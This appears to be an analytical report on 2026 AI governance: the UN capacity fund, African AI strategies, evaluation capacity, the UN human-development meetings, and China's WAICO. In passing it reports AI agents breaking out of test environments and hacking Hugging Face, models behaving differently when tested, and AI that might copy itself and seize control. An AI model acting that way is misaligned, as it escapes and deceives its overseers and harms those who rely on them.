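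When results come, they will be hard to measure. The United Nations panel complains that standard frameworks count money, courses and institutions but overlook whether people become more capable. Using AI can even reduce capacity. A clinic whose nurses come to rely on a chatbot may score well for adoption while their judgement gets worse.

### The proposed global fund

The idea of a UN fund for AI capacity came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened by Guterres. Its final report, published in September 2024, recommended a Global Fund on AI for the Sustainable Development Goals and a network of AI centres. A report on voluntary financing for capacity-building followed. General Assembly members had already called for more help with capacity in resolution 78/311, and governments put capacity first in the consultation before the Global Dialogue.

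Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026), the fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". He warned that without investment, many countries would be "logged out of the AI age". He said the sum was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company, which is true of the very largest companies.

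Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle were on course to invest about $770 billion in 2026, according to the estimate that the United Nations panel uses. The fund's $3 billion equals roughly a day and a half of that spending. An equal split among the 118 countries outside the main governance discussions would give each about $25 million. A small country could use that to train many teachers and regulators or assemble useful data in several languages, but spending it on chips would not bring the country close to the frontier. Guterres did not say in New Delhi how many years the money should last or how he would divide it.

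So far the fund is only a proposal. The panel wrote in July that the fund "may help", and on 23 November allAfrica still said Guterres "has proposed" it. Apparently no one has pledged or paid any money. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to decide whether to keep pushing for the fund.

### How African governments write about AI

Demand for capacity-building depends partly on what governments want AI for. In a July 2026 study, Iluobe and Selvan examined how African governments present AI. Besides the fourteen strategies and frameworks, they collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, covering ten countries and the African Union. They judged the collection too small and too mixed to sort by topic with software, so they read every document in full and coded it by hand.

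They rated each strategy on four dimensions. Tone could be enthusiastic, instrumental (treating AI as a development tool that needs managing) or cautious. Development emphasis measured how far a document presents AI as a driver of economic change and better public services. Safety measured how prominent ethics, governance and risk are, and framework depth measured how specific the document is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They sorted the speakers into "development champions", "governance advocates" and "strategic balancers". The strategic balancers combine strong ambitions for growth with some attention to risk.

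They also divided safety into proximate and structural safety. Proximate safety concerns harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime. Structural safety concerns the concentration of power, the weakening of democratic oversight and the possibility that advanced systems pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

The main finding is that all the governments emphasise development, while their attention to safety is uneven and mostly limited to near-term risks. The speeches follow a similar pattern to the strategies. Every government's speeches scored high on development except Morocco's, which scored medium. On safety, speeches from Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda scored low, and only Morocco's scored high. Where governments discussed risk, they wrote mainly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. None gave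 much attention to structural risks.

This result is partly due to the type of document, since a national AI strategy is largely a plan for using AI and is almost guaranteed to score high for development. Iluobe and Selvan accept that optimism about AI is not unique to Africa, but they did not apply their scheme to strategies from other continents. "Universal" therefore describes only the African documents, and the result does not show whether African governments are unusual.

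The ratings for safety are more informative because they vary, but they rest on judgement. Iluobe and Selvan do not report whether people rating the same document independently gave it the same score. Their categories also overlap. They treat the discussion of "platform power" in Kenya's strategy as an example of near-term concerns, yet they count concentrated power as a structural risk. Concentrated power is also a central complaint of people who put development first, so a government could score well on structural safety by worrying about dependence on foreign companies, without considering loss of control.

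Coding a government's documents gives good evidence of what it chose to make public, and can show how its message differs by audience. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored low, so reading only one would give the wrong impression. Coding cannot show what a government has paid for, what its officials discuss in private or whether anyone enforces a rule. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge much the same limits in their method. Their sample also leaves out most African countries, which have no AI strategy.

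### Testing models and responding to incidents

A useful test of capacity-building is whether it includes the ability to evaluate models and respond to incidents, because that ability serves both development and safety. The United Nations panel reports that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess frontier models. In this expertise, the divide is between the few places where companies build frontier AI and nearly everywhere else, rather than between North and South.

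In principle, AI capacity-building now includes evaluation and governance. An official from the UN's disaster office told the Geneva session that bridging the divide means enabling countries to "evaluate, and govern" AI as well as use it. According to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network (UNIN), the panel's November brief lists the capacity to evaluate and govern among the factors that decide whether a country benefits. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank has argued that developing countries should build safety into AI systems before deploying them widely.

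The programmes themselves offer much less support for safety work. Guterres's list of four items for the fund does not include testing, though the skills item could cover an evaluator's salary. The UNESCO figures are for general training, and UNOSSC's proposal for a study of AI in poorer countries does not mention evaluation or incidents. Iluobe and Selvan note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

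"Evaluation" can refer to quite different tasks, which is part of the difficulty. Many countries could test whether a health chatbot works in the local language, because native speakers can write the questions, clinicians can judge the answers, and no one needs access to the model's internals. The panel's brief recommends this kind of testing, which would also uncover some weak safeguards.

Testing whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack requires scarce specialists and often deeper access than ordinary customers have. The United Nations panel notes that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Training courses in poorer countries would not solve any of these problems. It would make little sense for 193 governments each to attempt such tests, but they could share a few institutes,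 provided that poorer countries can put questions to them and see the results.

Incident response is more local. Suppose criminals in East Africa use AI voices to empty people's mobile-money accounts, a kind of scam the panel mentions. Someone has to receive the reports, recognise the pattern, warn the public in the right languages and get the payment company to act. If the criminals use a commercial model, someone also has to reach its developer quickly. The EU will require providers of high-risk systems on its market to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep incident databases, but a regulator needs staff to use these reports or databases.

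The Bridgetown summit on AI safety, which Barbados and the UN held on 23 November 2026, addressed both safety and capacity. Guterres called for talks on a shared framework for managing AI risk, which would include independent evaluation of advanced models and support to help every country implement the measures. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, saying this "has to be a condition of the sale".

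Such a switch would help if a system Barbados had bought began to misbehave. It would not stop an agent that someone in another country was using to attack Barbados, because Barbados would not be that agent's customer. To deal with such an attack, the bank would need its own defenders, and the government would need a responsive contact at the laboratory. Barbados is also a very small market, so a supplier could refuse its terms at little cost. Suppliers would find it harder to refuse if Caribbean governments set the same terms together.

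## Human development and the meetings in Cairo, Mexico City and Xi'an

A country can gain AI capacity without its citizens gaining any more say over their own lives. A government with its own models and engineers might use them to improve clinics or to track its critics. Judging progress by human development, meaning expanding what people are able to do and be, distinguishes between these uses in a way that counting models and engineers does not. In 2026 the UN made human development the theme of a series of meetings on AI, including one in China.

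### Capabilities, growth and the goals

The idea owes most to the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach. Sen called the things a person does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in politics, "functionings". A person's capability is the range of functionings open to her. In one example, Sen compared a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Neither eats, but the person who is fasting could choose to, and a survey that recorded only calories would not show this difference.

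The UN Development Programme (UNDP) adopted this approach in its first Human Development Report (1990), which defined human development as "a process of enlarging people's choices". On this view, economic growth matters because of what people can do with the money. Two countries with the same income per head can differ widely in how long their people live and how many girls go to school.

UNDP's Human Development Index reflects this only in part, because it doesn't measure whether people have any power over the decisions that affect them. It scores a country from 0 to 1 on each of health, education and income, then multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so high scores elsewhere cannot easily offset a very low one. The scale for life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, so a country at 65 scores 45/65, or about 0.69. The income score uses a logarithm, so a rise from $1,000 to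 $2,000 a head adds as much as a rise from $20,000 to $40,000.

Human development also differs from progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. The goals are a list that governments negotiated, with a 2030 deadline, while human development is a standard for judging any such list. The UN Foundation's *People, Power, and AI* (2026) argues that any goals after 2030 will have to account for technology, and asks how AI changes the conditions under which countries achieve human development at all.

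Suppose an education ministry lets an AI system assign every pupil to a school and a course of study. Enrolment and exam results improve, and wages rise a few years later. The economy grows, the country moves closer to the education goal, and its score on the index goes up. But no pupil can refuse a placement, and no official understands the system well enough to overrule it. By Sen's standard, the pupils have gained a good deal but also lost something important, which none of the three measures would show.

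### "A matter of choice"

UNDP devoted its *Human Development Report 2025*, titled "A matter of choice", to AI. Its central argument is that AI's effect on people's lives depends less on what the technology can do than on what people decide to do with it. Conceição and Mutiso's summary of their talk on the report, also titled *A matter of choice*, describes progress on human development as at a 35-year low. This refers to the pace of improvement; the level of human development in the world was still rising, though slowly.

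For the report, UNDP surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, both rich and poor. Half thought AI could automate their jobs, but six in ten expected it to affect their employment positively, and only 13% feared it would lead to job losses. In countries with low or medium scores on the index, 70% expected AI to make them more productive, and two thirds expected to use it in education, health or work within a year.

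These answers are expectations, and people who have used AI very little may be poor judges of how it will affect their jobs. The answers are still evidence against the idea that people in poorer countries do not want the technology, but they are weak evidence about severe risks, since someone can be right about her own productivity without knowing whether anyone can control a frontier model.

The recommendations follow from the argument about choice. Scoop's *‘Alarming’ Slowdown In Human Development* lists three: modernise education and health systems, build an economy where people work with AI instead of competing with it, and put people at the centre of AI from design to deployment.

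Human agency is both something for designers to protect and a reason for confidence here. Conceição, who directs UNDP's Human Development Report Office, and Mutiso reject the idea that technology "just happens to us while we idly wait". Their argument answers fatalism well, since a minister can choose a tutor that gives hints over a chatbot that gives answers. It answers concerns about loss of control less well, because the ability to choose is itself at risk. People could freely make a series of choices about AI that leave them with fewer choices later.

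UNDP officials have since described the risks mainly in terms of inequality and weak institutions. In *Remarks by Ms Beate Trankmann at the Policy Dialogue on AI*, delivered in Beijing, Trankmann (2026) said that AI was evolving "almost unchecked". Her examples were credit-scoring models that wrongly rate women as high-risk and women's greater exposure to automation. She wanted governments to require tests for gender bias in areas such as lending and hiring. In Shanghai in July, UNDP's head, Alexander De Croo, said the greatest risk was that AI would arrive before the institutions, skills and safeguards to make it work for people (UNDP, 2026). He ranked this above the risk that countries fail to adopt AI. He called for stronger national capacity and did not single out frontier models.

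### From Cairo to New York

The UN series, AI and Human Development, was the project of Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed. The UN Office for Partnerships organised it with the host governments. Chinese accounts call it a "Global Dialogue", but it is separate from the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that member states held in Geneva in July. Officials, academics, companies, and religious and cultural figures took part in Mohammed's meetings, but they did not negotiate rules.

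Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty, opened the first meeting at Al-Azhar University in Cairo on 28 June, according to *وزير الخارجية يفتتح المائدة المستديرة الأولى لمبادرة الأمم المتحدة حول الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) in the Egyptian newspaper أخبار اليوم. The second took place in Mexico City on 23 and 24 July.

Much of the discussion in Mexico City was about dependence. Vazquez (2026), in *México llama a fortalecer la cooperación regional para el desarrollo ético*, quotes Mexico's science minister, Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez, who said that Latin America would depend on others unless it could turn knowledge into innovation. She pointed to Coatlicue, the national supercomputer Mexico is developing. Mohammed urged the region to write its own agenda and not be a footnote. Both were talking about the agency of countries and regions, whereas Sen's approach concerns individual people. A supercomputer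 that frees Mexico from foreign suppliers may or may not give a Mexican citizen more control over her life.

The speakers also discussed the dangers of AI. Mohammed compared AI to a genie in a bottle and said it brings both danger and profit, according to Tribuna's *ONU celebra segundo encuentro sobre IA y desarrollo humano* (2026). Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, pointed to a resolution before the UN General Assembly that aims to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, because such use raises the risk of accidental detonations or decisions that no human has authorised. He thus raised a catastrophic risk at a meeting about human development. Dina's *ONU celebra en México encuentro sobre IA y Desarrollo Humano* (2026) reports that he called regulating AI urgent.

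Velasco also quoted Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, published in May. In the passage that Cuarto Poder's *Celebran en México encuentro sobre IA y desarrollo humano* (2026) reproduces, the Pope warns that letting an algorithm select who is worthy, while nobody bears the weight of the decision, allows it to redraw the limits of human possibility.

The series continued after Xi'an in August with a meeting in Rome and ended with one in New York, during the General Assembly's 81st session. The Office for Partnerships also launched the promised *AI and Human Development Convenings Report*. The report is a record of insights and questions from the series, according to the United Nations' *What does it mean to be human* (2026), so it has much lower standing than a text that governments have negotiated. In New York, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, warned of "an increase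 in means without a growth in humanity", which is close to Sen's complaint about growth.

Mohammed encouraged the New York audience to move beyond worrying about whether AI could eventually threaten humanity and to ask how it already affects people. That is reasonable if the threat is remote, but some of it was already in the news. As the session opened, the UN's Scientific Panel described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked the platform Hugging Face, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Days earlier Mohammed's superior, António Guterres, had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, so the UN's two most senior officials were giving quite different advice about how much attention the danger deserves.

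### Risk at Xi'an

The Xi'an meeting, on 20 and 21 August, focused on robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. Participants discussed the effects on education, jobs and culture. According to the Xinhua report *联合国人工智能与人类发展全球对话在西安举办* (付, 2026), they also considered how to protect people's right to choose for themselves, along with social trust and cohesion.

China's Foreign Ministry was co-host, and much of the public record comes from the Chinese side, which had reason to stress agreement. *Center Invited to Participate in the UN Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, paraphrases Mohammed as saying that China sets the pace for AI development and that the UN hopes to help spread its capabilities abroad. The centre also reports a "consensus" that no single party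 should define AI's future. In People's Daily Online's *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman relays the participants' calls to put people first, share the opportunities and pay more attention to developing countries, but he names no particular danger.

Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, was more specific. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) went through Xi Jinping's four observations on AI from the Shanghai conference a month earlier. Discussing the one about risk, Sun said that some models reportedly have "the capability to attack critical infrastructure", but he did not name them. He said countries should work together to prevent abuse and malicious use.

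An attack on a power grid could do harm on a very large scale, and a development audience has good reason to fear one because clinics, water pumps and mobile payments all depend on electricity. Sun presented such an attack as misuse, in which a person directs an AI system at a target. He also repeated Xi's demand that AI remain under human control at all times, but did not describe how people might lose that control or how anyone would notice.

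The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, as in preventing attacks. In the Foreign Ministry's English text, Sun says that "AI safety and security" caused wide concern this year. *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026), a second translation, has only "AI safety". The word "security" in an English version therefore may not refer only to hacking and espionage.

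Sun compared development and security to "the two wings of a bird", each of which strengthens the other. The comparison fits cases where the two support each other, as when a country trains engineers who can both adapt a model and test it. It does not help a government choose between them, for example when six months of testing would delay a useful health service. Sun went further in his next sentence, saying that there will be no development where security is not guaranteed. Taken literally, this makes security a condition of development, and a government that believed it would sometimes have to hold a system back.

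Little else in the speech followed through on that. On development, Sun cited a Chinese action plan on capacity-building, a new World AI Cooperation Organization and the target of a "smart economy" by 2035. On security, he listed domestic rules on generative AI, a safety framework and work on new laws, but he proposed no joint testing of models and no shared limits on what they may do. He also called for more open-source AI without mentioning that anyone who downloads an open model, including the attackers he had warned about, can remove its safeguards.

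### Loss of control as a development failure

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen argued that freedom is both a means to development and part of what development is. Sun's argument is about means, since it holds that progress will fail without security. The capability view treats development as a growing power to shape one's own life, so losing control to AI systems would itself be a loss of development, even if people became richer and healthier.

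Mohammed, Velasco, Sun and De Croo did not draw this conclusion in their reported remarks. Velasco came closest when he quoted the Pope, but the encyclical's warning is about people who hand decisions over, and loss of control also covers cases where nobody can take those decisions back from the system.

Sen's own work suggests an objection. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he distinguished direct control over a decision from "effective freedom", which a person has when things turn out as she would choose, even if others decide. A public programme that eliminates malaria from a region makes people there freer in this sense, although few of them help run it. An AI system that nobody controls could perhaps do the same if it reliably gave people the lives they would have chosen.

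The comparison fails because people can correct a malaria programme by complaining about it, voting out the government that runs it, or stopping the spraying if it makes children ill. A system that people can't correct serves their wishes only as long as those wishes happen to match what it does. The first pupils whom the ministry's system places might be content, but their younger siblings may want something else.

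To count as a development failure, a loss of control would also have to reach systems that people depend on for work, public services or government. An agent that escapes from a test environment is a serious security incident, but it hardly changes what most people can do with their lives.

A harder problem is which humans are in control. A ministry could keep complete control of its AI and use it to watch and direct everyone else. This would meet Sun's demand for human control, but the country would still have gone backwards by Sen's standard. Safety researchers would not solve this problem by learning how to keep AI systems under control, which is one reason people who put development first care so much about who owns the systems.

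The capability view adds most where people hand over control slowly. One office after another lets a system make decisions because its decisions are usually good, until the staff who could have overruled it have retired. A regulator watching for incidents would see none, because this involves no attack or escaped agent. Asking pupils whether they could still refuse a placement would show the regulator early on that people were losing control.

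## China's case for AI as an international public good

Chinese officials often say that AI should be an "international public good", by which they mean, roughly, something that benefits every country. Most of what China offers other countries does not meet economists' stricter definition of a public good. A supplier can ration or withdraw goods that do not meet this definition, and so can gain influence over anyone who depends on them.

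### The economist's test

Economists call something a public good if its supplier cannot exclude anyone from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A lighthouse is one example.

In 1954 Paul Samuelson expressed the difference between private and public goods in two equations. When people share bread, their portions add up to the total, so X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Every ship can use all of a lighthouse's light, so X = x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ. A lighthouse is therefore worth building if its combined value to all the ships exceeds its cost. Suppose a carefully checked set of medical test questions in Kiswahili would cost $3 million and be worth $1 million to each of five health ministries. The total benefit of $5 million would justify making it, but no ministry would pay for it alone, and each has a reason to wait for the others. This is the usual argument for government funding, and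 it supports China's offers where they really are public goods.

| Item | Can the supplier exclude anyone? | Does one user leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | Hardly, once people have copied them | No |
| Computing power to run a model | Yes | Yes |
| A place on a training course | Yes | Yes |
| An AI weather-warning system | Yes, by choosing which countries get it | Hardly |

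Only published model weights come close to being a public good, and this applies only to the files themselves. A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep it, but needs chips and electricity to run it, and the developer may keep its next model closed. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China mentioned speculation that Chinese companies could not go on releasing weights for much longer. Training frontier models is expensive, and releasing them becomes riskier as they improve. The release of weights therefore depends on the interests of a few companies and their government.

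Chinese officials use the phrase more freely. In his keynote at the same conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said China was committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI". He listed a UN resolution, an action plan, a cooperation initiative and China's proposal for a new organisation. People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, applies the phrase to the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure, with its 4,000 projects and more than $1 trillion of investment. A port has an owner who can charge ships or turn them away, so it is not a public good in the economist's sense. In official usage the phrase means something closer to a contribution that other countries can benefit from.

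### From the 2023 initiative to a new organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China (2025) later submitted it to a UN commission on science and technology. The initiative's preamble describes AI as a source of great opportunities and hard-to-foresee risks, and asks countries to give equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety and security). The initiative also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and asks developers to keep AI under human control.

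In 2024 China put more emphasis on capacity-building. In July UN members adopted its proposal on the subject as resolution 78/311. The same month, the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) called for promoting AI while ensuring "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". In September China published its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which covered infrastructure, skills, data and governance. In it, China promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025.

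At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) lists the plan's principles as benefit to the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. China had already stated most of these principles in 2023. Over the three years, it added programmes and then a permanent body to carry them out.

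Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026), a commentary from a Hungarian university publisher, reports that the text was still not public two days later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a later account from a European standards project, links to a copy on Digital Watch and describes its main provisions. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join, and the Council may also admit observers and set up working groups. The English version of *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the stated aim as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

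Three days after the signing, a Chinese-language Xinhua report set out WAICO's priorities:

- Capacity-building, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research.
- Matching supply with demand, so that countries can combine their resources, apply AI in industry and build open-source software together.
- Support for the UN, including its Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals.

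*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body for post-Soviet communications agencies, also lists harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together among WAICO's functions. Some Chinese commentators expect much more. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which credits WAICO with a fund for training and computing power, common classifications of model risk, and joint responses to cross-border AI attacks. Those functions would make WAICO much more useful for safety, but the official priorities include none of them.

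Xinhua also reported that WAICO membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. This makes the organisation easy to join but unlikely to produce agreement on limits for dangerous systems, unless members can agree on which limits are necessary.

WAICO is not yet fully running. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that China had been the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, as Yicai reported.

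### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC names 37 of the members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. They include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran, Vietnam, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half the world's population, though some 1.4 billion of those people live in China.

The United States, the EU's member states, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand stayed out of WAICO. Ludovika attributes the American absence to opposition to regulating AI, but rivalry with China seems a better explanation, since WAICO has so little power to regulate. Ludovika suggests that the EU stayed out because WAICO is unlikely to fit the approach reflected in the bloc's own AI Act. It links India's absence to the country's hostility towards Pakistan and towards China's support for Pakistan's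 army.

SESEC's list also leaves out many developing countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Rwanda, as well as Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines in South-East Asia. WAICO is therefore a large group of developing countries, but it cannot claim to represent the Global South as a whole.

Before the signing, Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that it would set no political condition for entry, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. The Partnership, founded in 2020, asks its members to share a commitment to human rights and democratic values. The predictions have held up well so far. Of the 37 states that SESEC names, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are also full members of the Partnership, which has invited Malaysia.

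Guey and colleagues also compared WAICO with fourteen other bodies and texts. They scored each for its emphasis on several principles and combined the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel scored 0, and the EU's AI Act scored −2. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combined a high score with membership open to every state.

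The map usefully shows who may join and what each body emphasises, but the index subtracts safety from development, so a body that cares about both can get the same score as one that cares about neither. If each principle scores at most 1, WAICO could reach +2 with full marks for safety and none for rights. The index therefore can't show that WAICO neglects safety, and any argument that it does must rest on what its members ask it to do.

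### Xi's speech in Shanghai

The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July and drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Xi opened it in person for the first time, with a speech organised around four "observations".

He began with growth, urging countries to share technology and encourage open source. He then turned to risk, saying that AI should be a "trusted tool" and that governments need laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to prevent misuse and keep it "always under human control". Next, he said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations and should reflect humanity's common values. He finished with international cooperation. He recognised the UN's "important role", called for common rules and standards, and asked countries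 to help the Global South build capacity and so avoid a "new historical injustice".

China then promised to provide 5,000 places on training and seminar programmes for developing countries over five years. It also promised to set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and to enable 30 countries to use its weather-warning system, MAZU.

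Five thousand places over five years, shared equally among the more than 130 members of the G77, works out to fewer than eight per country per year. This could still be valuable if each place meant a year of supervised work with engineers, but much less so if it meant a week of seminars. Xi did not specify what a place would involve. None of the promises concerned testing models or responding to incidents.

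In his passage on risk, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He named nobody, but the obvious target is the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The objection has some force, since a government can cite security to justify a policy that mainly protects its companies. Taken broadly, though, it would also rule out controls that slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and it could soon apply to China. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the DigiChina collection that, according to media reports, Beijing may restrict access to some Chinese open models. Its motive could be safety or a wish to keep technology at home.

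The conference's chair also issued a fifteen-point summary, which Jiemian published as the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. Most of the points concern growth, open source, data, energy, jobs and standards, but the chair was more specific than Xi about risks from advanced models. The chair warned that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, so leading companies should proceed "with prudence", fit their models with guardrails and deploy them safely. The chair also said that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide and that their actions should be traceable. The summary is not binding, and the chair did not propose an inspector, a test or a deadline.

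### *Anquan*, *kekong* and loss of control

Chinese officials say that AI must be *anquan* (safe) and *kekong* (controllable), and both terms are broader than their English translations.

Xinhua's Chinese report of the WAICO signing uses the word *anquan* to describe how AI should develop, and the Foreign Ministry's English version translates it as "safe". The official English version of Xi's speech uses "secure and controllable" in one paragraph and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. *Anquan* is also part of the Chinese term for "national security" and covers political stability. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values", so a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party can fail a test of *anquan* even if it endangers no one.

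*Kekong* means "controllable", but does not specify who controls what. Arcesati lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its possible meanings. Officials often use it in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", for technology that China can make without foreign suppliers. A model that runs on Chinese chips might be *kekong* in this sense even if nobody understands how it will behave.

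Xi used a different word, *shikong* ("loss of control"), near the end of his speech, when he said that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known mention of the danger in connection with AI specifically, though he had raised it in January about future technologies in general.

Specialists disagree about what Xi meant. Alignment researchers usually have in mind a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and resists correction. Arcesati doubts that Xi's speech or other signals from the leadership show concern about this. The strongest sign of it she finds is his reference to "inherent and secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could include a flaw in a model's design. She also points to an essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech. The essay treats human control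 more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power, and she contrasts this with the emphasis on superintelligence in Western debates. The contrast may be overdrawn, because some safety researchers also count a gradual transfer of decisions to AI as a loss of control.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a more definite change. In her account, Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly, towards the end of a speech, because Chinese models were too far behind for the gravest risks to seem urgent. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, Xi has given safety a prominent place and called for early warnings. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic and whether any action will follow.

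Chinese technical guidance is more explicit than Xi was. In its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, a national standards committee warned that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try "to seize control from humans". This is very close to what alignment researchers fear, though the committee classed it as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order. The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. The idea was therefore familiar in official circles well before Xi's speech, and he was probably not using the word loosely.

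But the framework is guidance that companies do not have to follow. Lu says China still focuses on the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the underlying models. Schaefer expects more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. If the government introduced such tests and they covered whether a model resists correction, they would be better evidence of how it understands loss of control than another speech would be.

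### Development policy, influence or both

China's emphasis on development seems more than tactical. It has been consistent since 2023, and governments asked for much the same thing before the Global Dialogue, when they ranked capacity-building as their top priority. Applications such as flood warnings for farmers are also useful regardless of China's motives.

China also stands to gain much from WAICO. Schaefer describes it as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way of "pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its combination of chips, models and software. WAICO's role in matching supply with demand fits this reading. Few advanced models come from outside the United States and China, so China will be the main supplier within WAICO and the other members will mostly be customers. Shared standards could strengthen China's position if they are based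 on Chinese products. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road and asks whether its openness will lead to real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese standards in practice.

Chinese replies to such suspicions stress equality and choice. According to Xinhua, WAICO membership does not affect a country's cooperation with anyone else. When the US State Department warned that China might export "techno-authoritarian governance", the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) called this kind of criticism "more reflex than reasoned". It argued that WAICO addresses a real imbalance, since three economies produce more than three quarters of AI patents. The point about concentration is fair, but China is surely one of those three economies.

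The Zhongjiao institute goes further and accuses American companies of using open models to lock in customers, while it says China offers Qwen and DeepSeek without geopolitical conditions. The lack of conditions is an advantage to a country that fears sanctions. But Chinese companies can also use open models to win customers. Schaefer thinks the popularity of China's open models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

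Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would keep its promises of equality and respect for other cultures if doing so conflicted with its politics. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting developers in Taiwan who are building a language model from local government data and minority languages to reduce dependence on Chinese models.

By the economist's test, China's influence is likely to come mainly from what it can withhold. It can decide which officials get training, which countries get the weather system and who may rent its computers. Once a ministry has downloaded model weights, China cannot recall them, so they give it little leverage over that ministry except through future versions and technical support.

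Governments that deal with China have their own reasons for doing so. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China, according to Caixin Global. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted practical results, such as better access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted help against online fraud and human trafficking. He welcomed China's participation in a Thai intelligence-sharing platform, which did not require Thailand to sign the WAICO agreement.

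Ludovika takes a bleaker view of the African members, saying that Ethiopia and Kenya "had little choice" but to return China's earlier favours. It cites large infrastructure projects as the reason but gives no evidence that either government felt obliged. Both could have joined because it required little of them and might be useful, especially as they remain free to work with other partners.

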